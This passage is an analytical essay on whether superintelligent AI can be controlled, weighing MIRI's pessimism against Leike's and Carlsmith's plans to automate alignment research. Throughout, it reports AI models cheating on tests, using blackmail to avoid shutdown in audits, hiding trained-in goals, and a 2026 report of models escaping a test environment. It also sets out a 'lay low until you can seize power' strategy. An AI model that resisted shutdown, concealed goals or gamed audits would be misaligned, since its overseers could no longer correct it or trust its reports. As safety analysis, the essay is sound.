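People can also influence whether an AI resists control in the first place. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, accept that controlling a much more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape, but they point out that designers decide what its goals are and how it pursues them. In their view, greater intelligence is no threat as long as the system tries only to help us achieve our own goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws the same contrast. He puts our chances of controlling a superintelligence from outer space at roughly zero, but says that fortunately we don't have to do that. Tobias Baumann adds that developers can choose an AI's internal structure, whereas an employer cannot redesign an employee. He also notes that developers need only one approach that works.

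Babies get much more capable adults to look after them without having any say in the adults' goals. Yampolskiy uses this example himself and observes that the babies are safe but not in control. An AI that cared for humanity in the same way would be a kind guardian, but for people to control it, its goals would also have to include accepting correction and shutdown.

Everitt and Hutter's reply holds only if developers can choose an AI's goals. Norbert Wiener doubted that a creator is sure to win against its creation. In a passage from *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), quoted in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), he discussed the Devil's game with God for the soul of Job. God created the Devil, but may lose to him unless God is omnipotent. AI developers are far from omnipotent. They choose the training, but it might produce goals that nobody chose, as the story of Agent-4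 illustrates.

Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that an AI would transcend its programming, just as people have overcome their "evolutionary programming" by caring about humanity and not just their own tribe. This comparison is better evidence that training can fail to instil the intended goal. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes but never made doing so their overriding goal, so they had no such goal to overcome when they came to care about strangers.

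The goal must also remain safe as the AI becomes more capable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* warns that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and defend itself against interference. A goal that sounds harmless could therefore start the contest that the designers hoped to avoid. The goal also has to survive every round of self-improvement. Gandhi's refusal to press the button is a reason for hope, but an AI with a bad goal would have just as much reason to protect that goal, so developers would have to discover the mistake while they could still correct it.

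Finally, whoever builds a superintelligence has to use the advantage. Yampolskiy accepts that, in theory, developers can choose an AI with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He notes that a major AI conference attracts more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there may attract about 100. He infers that safety-minded researchers have a 1% chance of building the first human-level general AI. Even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he gives them at most a 9% chance.

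Attendance figures are a poor guide to who will build such a system, because a few companies do most frontier AI work and could all adopt a safe method once somebody found it. The estimate also doesn't support the claim that no safe design is possible. If the 9% could succeed, a controllable superintelligence is possible, and the remaining claim is a prediction that other people will build an unsafe one first.

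## The view that control is possible but will come too late

Yudkowsky thinks people could learn to build a superintelligence safely if they had enough time, but he doubts they will get it. On this view, researchers with 200 years and no penalty for failure would probably succeed. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky imagined a research project on an island, with pay to match the top hedge funds, where people could study general AI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. He said he still would not feel relaxed, because the researchers would be working to an unknown deadline.

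In a 2022 forum post, Soares says it is a misconception that he finds alignment extraordinarily hard on a technical level. He calls it "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", which may be harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or easier because people can observe their own minds at work. Unlike Yampolskiy, he does not demand certainty. He considers the search for provable guarantees silly, and would call a general AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He fears that people will fail to meet even this standard, mainly because almost nobody works on the parts of the problem he considers central.

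MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The institute can easily imagine that aligning a superintelligence will take several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky was already this pessimistic on April Fool's Day 2022, when he wrote in a post that was only ostensibly a joke that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

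### The argument in five steps

MIRI's essay *The Problem*, Soares's posts and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares all make roughly the same argument:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, and do not design what happens inside.
2. Training shapes how a system behaves, but does not fix what it ends up wanting.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
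4. Methods that work on weak systems fail on strong ones.
5. Nobody can repair the first failure with a system strong enough to win.

None of these steps rules out a safe design. MIRI expects that people could in principle build AI without such defects, but regards this as a long-term hope that is unrealistic for the systems companies will build soon. The steps also depend on one another. For example, as long as people can still correct a system with the wrong goal, it is only a nuisance.

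### Grown by training

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but in machine learning they write an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network performs well. In a television interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton compared designing this algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. People don't really understand how the resulting networks do what they do.

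People often use things safely without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see from experience what it did. AI developers also test their systems extensively. This is a good reply to the first step on its own. But if an AI system, unlike aspirin, could recognise a test and had a reason to pass it dishonestly, experience would be a much poorer guide, and developers would need some way to examine the system's internal workings.

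Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, could supply one. MIRI doubts this would be enough. It argues that a network has no separate circuits for bad behaviour, since the same persistence counts as "good hustle" in one setting and power-seeking in another. If developers train a system until their tools no longer detect dangerous thoughts, they may only have taught it to think them in a form the tools miss. Soares wants much more interpretability research, but thinks it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on an AI far more capable than today's and people could use what they learned to point that AI at a chosen goal. Even partial success might give people the time MIRI says they lack, if a tool reliably caught one dangerous system.

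### Coins, sweeteners and what training leaves open

*IABIED Book Review*, named after the initials of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates the second step with a video game called CoinRun. In 2022 researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in training, so even a million more levels of the same kind would not have taught the AI which one the researchers wanted.

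Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, where a system acquires a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In a failure of outer alignment, the developers reward the wrong thing, as in Bostrom's story of the AI that maximises happiness. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. Developers cannot yet make a superintelligence pursue a goal they choose, so MIRI thinks they are a long way from having to worry about choosing the wrong one.

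The main example in this literature is again human evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex instead of a wish to have as many descendants as possible. These drives led to much the same behaviour as that wish would have, until people invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. People now understand what natural selection favoured, but few have changed their goals to match.

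One remedy is more varied training. If the researchers had moved the coin around from the beginning, running to the end would have earned less reward, and the AI would probably have learned to look for the coin. Developers of language models can likewise search for situations where a model misbehaves and train it on those. Evolution involved no such foresight, and Soares concedes that people who foresee the difficulty have a better chance than evolution did.

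This remedy works only for differences that developers can bring out in training. Bostrom's worry about an AI that behaves well while people test it also applies. MIRI compares such testing to offering someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse real power. Developers can stage a false opportunity, but they learn little if the AI recognises it as false.

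Training does not pick an AI's goals at random, so one claim reported in the *Review* seems too strong. Yudkowsky and Soares treat human values as a tiny target among all possible goals, and the *Review* compares hitting it by chance to assembling a Boeing 747 by shuffling metal parts. But the CoinRun AI learned a goal that was wrong but closely related to the right one, and it would have been astonishing if it had learned to avoid coins. The book's argument therefore also needs the premise that an AI with goals close to human values would still be fatal. Yudkowsky supports this premise by arguing that a future with everything people value except conscious experience would be worthless, although it would differ from a good one in only one respect.

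An AI that lets people survive may be easier to build than one that shares all their values. Soares considers the suggestion that an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to know that people object to being killed, and that many slightly different goals might include deferring to its operators. He agrees that this would be easier, but objects that nobody has explained how to give an AI such a goal and keep it in place as the AI becomes more capable.

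### Why a goal might resist correction

The third step relies on the point that survival and power help with almost any goal. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill. Anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goal is an obstacle, just as a wall would be, and a capable and persistent AI would look for a way round.

Many people object that current models show no such drive. A chatbot answers a question and stops, and it does not try to prevent its developer from replacing it with a newer version. MIRI replies that the chatbots of 2024 were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that this is connected to their lack of drive. Finishing a long project requires returning to the same aim after each setback, so MIRI expects AI to become more single-minded as it gets better at such work. It cites OpenAI's o1 model of 2024 as an early case,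 because o1 planned further ahead than earlier models and also acted more tenaciously.

This reply makes the third step testable, because AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks, and their behavior in the incidents of 2026 is part of the evidence. MIRI's evidence from 2024 is weaker than it looks. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" study, a model hid instructions from its evaluators and made clumsy calculations about when to lie, but the researchers had trained those instructions into it. The study showed that a model can conceal a goal. It didn't show that ordinary training produces a goal that a model would have reason to conceal.

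Persistence at a task is also different from having a lasting goal of one's own. A builder can work stubbornly on a house for a year and still stop the day the client cancels. An AI that aimed to finish a job only as long as its user wanted it finished would have no reason to resist being stopped. MIRI's argument depends on training being unlikely to produce this kind of aim, so its third step relies heavily on the second.

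To illustrate how hard such an aim would be to instil, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes enormous capability, which a dangerous system would also have. If the AI succeeded, its developers would have shown that they could direct it to a chosen task and keep it from doing anything more. Soares considers an easier version, in which an AI turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond and does not have to stop. He thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build even that AI reliably.

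### Capabilities that outrun alignment

Developers get current models to follow instructions and accept limits, so MIRI has to explain why the same methods would stop working. Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. A system generalises when it does well in situations unlike those in its training. He expects some AI to one day begin generalising very well, mastering fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them, while its good behaviour does not extend to the new situations. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn."

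The reason Soares gives is that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who believes that a beam can carry twice its real load will find out when the beam breaks, whatever she is building and why. False beliefs and bad planning hurt performance on every task, so many different kinds of training push an AI towards the same general skill at thinking. But no beam breaks because an engineer cares more about money than about the people who cross the bridge. Soares compares general competence to a well that many systems will slide into, and says that an AI at the bottom could have any goal.

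He tells the story of a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment was easy. When one of the AIs makes the turn, its habit of forming accurate beliefs carries over to the real world, because accuracy is useful for any goal. It loses the habit of letting people switch it off, because it now sees further ahead and can tell that being switched off would defeat whatever goal it has.

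Recursive self-improvement is one way this could happen, but Soares doesn't rely on it. People outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains. He also points out that much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Similarly, he expects an AI to gain many of its abilities outside the training that was supposed to align it.

This last point answers an objection that Soares attributes to a researcher named Vivek Hebbar, though he admits he may not have it exactly right. The objection is that each correction in training carries information about what people want as well as how to get it, so an AI trained long enough against the right standard should become capable and aligned together. This is a good objection for abilities that come from training, but it doesn't cover what an AI learns afterwards from its own notes, new tools or other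 AIs, unless developers keep correcting it while it learns. How well alignment can keep pace with ability therefore depends partly on how companies build and use these systems, which they can change.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the turn will not happen. He expects future advances to resemble past ones, which caused "ordinary engineering challenges" but did not make existing alignment techniques useless. He wrote that progress since GPT-3 had been fast but smooth.

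Soares concedes that those who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, because he expects that people have already seen most of the warning signs. He names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence that contradicted his own view, or AIs that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn. But he has not specified the thresholds, and hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

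Smooth progress should make the sharp turn seem less likely, but it falls well short of ruling it out. Suppose someone gives the turn a 50% chance of ever happening and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely to come with any of the next ten generations of AI. After four generations without one, the probability should fall to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 38%. If the turn can happen only near or above the human level, as the comparison with chimpanzees implies, smooth progress below that level is almost no evidence against it.

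### The single decisive attempt

MIRI accepts that modern AI methods, though unpredictable, eventually produce working systems because developers can try many approaches until one succeeds. It argues that this trial and error stops working with the first system able to defeat humanity. Mistakes with earlier systems lose money or cause embarrassment, but a mistake with that system may leave nobody to correct it.

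Suppose each attempt at something has an even chance of success, independently of the others. A team that can make five attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, while a team that cannot survive a failure has to succeed on its first attempt, a 50% chance. If five companies each make one attempt, and any failure is fatal to everyone, the chance that all five succeed is about 3%. This is why MIRI doesn't think it would be enough for one careful company to hold back or succeed. But the 3% may be too low, because a company that succeeded early might use its AI to prevent the other attempts. Soares recommends something like this, giving the first general AI a limited goal that would end the period of danger and leaving the larger questions for later.

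The argument also requires that a strong system would win a conflict with humanity. MIRI imagines such a system as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to almost two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments would keep their work from speeding up as much as their thinking, but it expects such a mind to plan carefully and test little, like the designers of a space probe.

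The best objection to the fifth step is that developers will have many chances to correct their mistakes before the decisive attempt. If capabilities grow gradually, there will be AIs capable enough to try to deceive people but too weak to get away with it. Developers would learn from each one they caught, and an alarming case might persuade governments to act. When MIRI reposted its essay on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, a commenter argued that MIRI's overall case effectively relies on a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid move from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. Without one, the commenter thought, the essay's arguments would support the weaker conclusion that AI is extremely dangerous and our survival is uncertain.

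MIRI gives two reasons to doubt that people will learn from early failures. First, the earliest AIs to plot against their evaluators do it badly, so observers conclude too soon that such behaviour is harmless. Second, an AI that understood its position would wait. The essay observes that even fairly unintelligent people can follow the strategy "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power". But waiting would hide the problem completely only if the earliest AIs were skilled enough to conceal their aims, and by MIRI's own account they are not. Gradual progress would therefore probably produce warnings. It remains uncertain whether anyone would draw the right lesson from them, and whether the fixes would hold for the next system.

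In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that controlling a superintelligence would combine the difficulties of three notoriously hard kinds of engineering. Nobody can reach a space probe to repair it after launch, so its builders must find every serious fault beforehand. A nuclear reactor contains a self-amplifying process that moves faster than its operators can react, with a narrow margin between producing power and running out of control. A secure computer system must withstand attackers who search for the one unusual input its designers overlooked.

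Steven Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed in 1999, to explain the first comparison. Tests on Earth can only approximate the Martian atmosphere, so the landing was the first full trial. The loss cost more than a hundred million dollars, but NASA's engineers studied what might have gone wrong, and in 2008 they landed Phoenix, a craft of closely related design. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not get a second chance like this after failing to control a superintelligent AI.

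Difficult first attempts sometimes succeed, as Viking 1 did in 1976 when it became the first American craft to try to land on Mars. Its builders understood gravity and rocket engines precisely, and Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody understands AI that way. The comparison with spacecraft is therefore a reason to wait until AI researchers have knowledge closer to that of Viking's engineers, or a method that doesn't require it. It doesn't show that a first attempt must fail.

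### Who works on the hard part

Whether control will come too late depends on how long the problem takes to solve and on how people use the time they have. Soares and MIRI are most pessimistic about the second. Soares thinks nearly all safety researchers are working on something other than this problem. In a second post from 2022, he considers whether each of the main research plans of the time would survive the sharp left turn. He warns that he is responding to imagined versions of his colleagues and has probably misunderstood some of them.

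One plan was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that keeping a powerful AI truthful is as hard as keeping it to any other goal. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers could catch deception early. Soares compares this to scanning our ancestors' brains throughout evolution. The scans might be easy to read until one species invented language and abstract mathematics, and then become unreadable just when they mattered most. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which has goals of its own. Soares thinks the services would either be too weak to matter or contain a general intelligence that was just as hard to control. He praises John Wentworth's search for concepts that any intelligent mind would share, because it tries to address the hard part of the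 problem, but he doubts it will succeed.

This survey is only as convincing as the sharp left turn hypothesis. Someone who expects alignment to carry over from one generation of AI to the next would conclude that most of the same researchers are working on the right things. The complaint about neglect is therefore not independent evidence for the rest of the argument.

MIRI also doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would pick out solutions that don't kill everyone. The person in charge would have to recognise real experts among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own proposals, and be willing to reject every proposal at first. If MIRI is right, spending more on safety would do much less to bring control sooner than supporters of that spending hope. This view is hard to test, though, because nobody has yet completed such a programme.

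### Promises that did not last

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to that point. In the announcement, which MIRI quotes, OpenAI admitted that its existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" because they rely on people being able to supervise the AI.

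Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said the company was cutting corners on safety and had left his team badly short of resources. The plan had run for less than a quarter of its intended time, so its end is weak evidence about whether the research could have worked. It is much stronger evidence for the institutional half of the argument, because a company that had publicly described the problem as unsolved did not sustain its main effort to solve it.

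OpenAI also reorganised its other safety work repeatedly. In 2023 Aleksander Mądry set up a Preparedness team to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. The company moved him to a different role the following year (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). In 2025 the newsletter Obsolete described further leadership changes and cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside the company it was hard to find out which safety promises OpenAI had made and whether it had kept them. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the members of another team, which worked to keep its systems safe and consistent with human values (Ropek, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, 2026). The team's leader became OpenAI's chief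 futurist.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that her outlet should have asked the company for comment first. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

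The two accounts differ less than their headlines do. Both describe senior staff in charge of separate areas such as biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The accounts disagree over whether this still amounts to one team. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all the risks together, which matters if a danger falls between two areas. But the report does not show that OpenAI stopped assessing catastrophic risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. Experienced people have still left. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists three recent departures reported by the *Financial Times*: ethics chief Chloe Bakalar, safety leader Johannes Heidecke and chief futurist Joshua Achiam.

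Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, has weakened a commitment too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that if one developer pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But the change also makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when Vinge expected competition to favour the more dangerous machine.

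## The view that each generation of models can be made safe in turn

Jan Leike, who accused OpenAI of cutting corners on safety when he resigned in 2024, is one of the field's optimists. He now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. His essay *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) is subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable."

Leike accepts part of the pessimists' case. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive today could work it out. But he thinks people need to align only the next generation of AI, which will be somewhat more capable than the present one, and can then use it to help align the generation after that.

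### Why Leike became more hopeful

Early in 2025, Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. AI companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever succeeds at a task. Some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied often, and most would use blackmail in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike later admitted that the memo had not aged well.

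He changed his mind because simple remedies worked. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing. One AI tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. A second AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May. A modest amount of extra training material reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to nearly zero.

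A model that recognised the audit could earn a good result without being aligned. Leike's team checked the models' internal activity for such recognition and concluded that it explained little of the improvement. When they removed some training data that had made one model suspicious of tests, it became less suspicious and also behaved better. This is reassuring, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own products, and Leike calls the auditing very imperfect. Other bad behaviour has persisted. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks.

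Leike doesn't claim his remedies would work on a superintelligence. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce. Later they will have to improve a model's score on a test they can't inspect and don't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says nobody has solved it.

### A chain of hand-overs

Leike wants AI to do much of the work on that hard problem. People would then aim to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Such a model could be much less dangerous than a superintelligence. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), written while he was at OpenAI, he pointed out that the model would not need an internet connection, a lasting memory or much knowledge of biology. Precautions that would never contain a superintelligence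 might therefore be enough to contain this model.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning behind this view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares a route on which people do all the research themselves with one on which they first build trustworthy AI researchers as good as the top human experts. Building these researchers should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could manage the whole task alone, they could also manage it with AI help, and probably faster. The second route might also succeed where the first would fail. Both routes fail if no amount of human-level research would be enough, which would follow from Yampolskiy's claim that no safe design exists.

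Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt the plan but describe it clearly. In outline, it has five steps:

1. People establish that a first AI, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent 1. They write code, run experiments, and attack their own methods to find weaknesses.
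3. The researchers combine all their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the assessment is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 into use. Otherwise the research continues.
5. Agent 1 joins the workforce and helps to align Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

People delegate more with each round. At first they choose the research questions and write the assessment themselves. Later the agents propose new lines of research and write most of the assessment, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. Carlsmith stresses that people can keep checking the work even after AI can do it as well as they can.

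The plan has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose there are ten hand-overs between the first agent and a superintelligence, and each has a 99% chance of producing an aligned successor. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 95% each, it falls to about 60%. For the whole chain to be 99% reliable, each hand-over would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

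This calculation assumes every failure is final, but people who notice one in time can go back and try again. Suppose 5% of attempts produce a misaligned successor, but people catch four out of five of these before using them. Only 1% of attempts would do lasting damage, and the chance of completing the chain would rise from 60% to about 90%. The hand-overs are also unlikely to be independent. A method that works once may keep working, which would make the chain safer than the calculation suggests, but each new agent may be harder to check than the last.

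### Judging research and producing it

The plan saves time only if judging research takes people less effort than doing it. Leike argued in a 2022 essay that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. The same is probably true of many problems in the large family that Agarwal's argument relies on, because computers can check their solutions quickly. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can tell a good phone from a bad one without being able to build either.

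Science is closer to what Leike needs, and his main example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a NeurIPS paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment in which separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one. But they would have agreed about 63% of the time even if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. The experiment shows that reviewers share a standard, but not that the standard picks out true results, since committees can agree on a paper that is wrong.

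Leike lists cases where judging work is harder than producing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. He also worries that a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If reviewers suspect that a program is dangerous, they cannot just run it to see what it does, and writing a new one might be easier than checking it.

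A comment in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* goes further, arguing that if people select the alignment proposals that look best to them, they also select for proposals that fool them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Leike accepts that the law applies to any measure of research quality, but thinks some measures can remain useful for a while.

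The sudoku comparison also doesn't fully support Leike's argument. A reviewer can quickly confirm a flaw that somebody points out, but a safety assessment has to establish that a model has no fatal flaw, which can be far harder, as Yao's result illustrates. AI critics can help by finding flaws for people to confirm, but a lack of reported flaws is reassuring only if the critics are good at finding flaws and report the ones they find.

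Leike's best reply is that human research has the same weakness. If nobody could recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, a person who found one could not convince anyone else to use it. Carlsmith thinks the two cases differ because people usually have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and such evidence may be harder to get about an AI.

### What failure so far can show

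Paul Christiano, who worked with Leike on training AI from people's preferences, thinks that not having solved many AI safety problems yet shouldn't be much evidence about their difficulty, according to Bergal (2019). Suppose one problem would take 10,000 years of researchers' work and another 100,000. After the first 1,000 years of work, both would probably be unsolved, so an observer could not tell which was harder.

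Christiano also thinks that many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. If alignment were such a problem, this would be a reason for hope, because the existing proofs rule out only a general test for safety. But nobody can yet state exactly what would count as a solution to alignment, as mathematicians can for their problems. Even precisely stated problems, such as Goldbach's conjecture, can take longer than 100 years.

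The argument is stronger against the claim that superintelligent AI can never be controlled than against the claim that it won't be controlled in time. A solution that took 80 years would prove Yampolskiy wrong but might come too late to be useful. Christiano has other reasons for being more optimistic than MIRI about timing. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that he thinks people will have several separate chances to avoid a catastrophe, so another could still succeed if one fails. He also thinks people who are not worried now may become worried as AI approaches the human level. Soares expects most sceptics to remain sceptical until it is too late, so they disagree about how people will behave as well as about the technical problem.

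### Steam engines and moon landings

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, takes a position between Leike's and MIRI's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would. But he thinks researchers have hardly encountered the problems that are expected to make alignment hard.

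In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways training might produce a misaligned AI and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic. He reviewed them almost two years later.

| What might go wrong | Estimate in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces an AI with harmful goals of its own | 5–10% | It has not happened, even with much larger models, and the chance is now about 1–5% |
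| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | It has happened, but only with personas that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Companies have done too little of this training to find out |

A persona is a character that the model plays. Misaligned personas have so far often written down their bad intentions in plain language. Hubinger thinks crude behaviour like blackmail comes from fiction about AI. A more capable model could imitate how it predicts a real misaligned superintelligence would behave, and that character would be much better at hiding its intentions.

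Long tasks worry Leike most, for much the same reason they worry MIRI. An AI that learns to run a company for years will earn more reward if it gathers money and influence, so it may develop lasting goals and a reason to hide them during training. His success in removing visible misbehaviour is only weak evidence against this danger.

Hubinger rates the difficulty of alignment on a scale devised by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and the P vs. NP problem to impossible. The P vs. NP problem, open since 1971, asks whether computers can quickly find every solution that they can quickly check. If developers only have to find visible faults and train them away, Hubinger expects them to succeed and rates alignment no harder than the steam engine. But he thinks it could easily be as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat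 sceptical that it is as hard as P vs. NP. Yampolskiy would rate it impossible.

Even a problem only as hard as building the steam engine could defeat people who got just one attempt at it. Inventors spent decades improving steam pumps before Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered wagon in 1769, and it reportedly ran into a wall because it lacked adequate brakes. With a superintelligence, a similar oversight might be fatal, and a company in a hurry might also skip safety work that it knew how to do. The chance of failure therefore doesn't depend only on where the problem falls on Olah's scale of difficulty.

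Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, denies that people get only one attempt. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that new models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far been only slightly better than their predecessors. He therefore expects that no single model will gain a decisive advantage, and that people can fail many times and learn from it. This is a good answer to the fear that a model will suddenly overpower everyone. But a model that helps design its successor can do lasting damage without overpowering anyone, as Agent-4 does in the scenario *AI 2027*.

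Hubinger supports the plan to automate alignment research but thinks people should still work on the hard parts now. The first AIs to do this research will probably need a lot of human help, and aligning them may already require solving some of the hard problems. People who had never worked on those problems would also be bad at judging an AI's attempts to solve them.

### Errors that nobody notices

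Bowkis and colleagues think that even if every agent is honest, the plan could lead a company to conclude that a dangerous model is safe. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and people are often bad at judging it. Developers cannot give a model the opportunity to seize power to see whether it would, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or small models deliberately made deceptive. Someone then has to decide how much the results reveal about the real model.

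Other sciences survive errors of judgement because later experiments correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they took decades to abandon the idea without doing much harm. But if an alignment team is wrong about its central idea, the company may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people miss. AI also makes mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would alert the model being tested. The amount of work could also force reviewers to hurry.

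The final assessment can be wrong even if each separate study is right. Suppose the researchers start with a 50% chance that Agent 1 is scheming. They then get ten favourable results, each twice as likely if the agent is honest as if it is scheming. If the results are independent, the odds in favour of honesty become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI works, they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at about 33%. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share an assumption because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

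Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that lack a clear standard. He hopes to avoid many of these tasks by turning research goals into measurements, such as the results of automated audits. For the rest, he would let models try many ideas and repeatedly replicate the most interesting results. Replication would remove chance errors, but not errors that every copy of the model makes.

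Carlsmith gives a more detailed answer, which distinguishes research that people can score with a number, ordinary experimental science, and what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a good record of judging experiments but a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy. He therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first, then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research.

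In one such experiment, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training and see whether physicists from other fields could reach the same results with the AI's help. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones, to learn whether it might be reliable on problems too hard for anyone to check.

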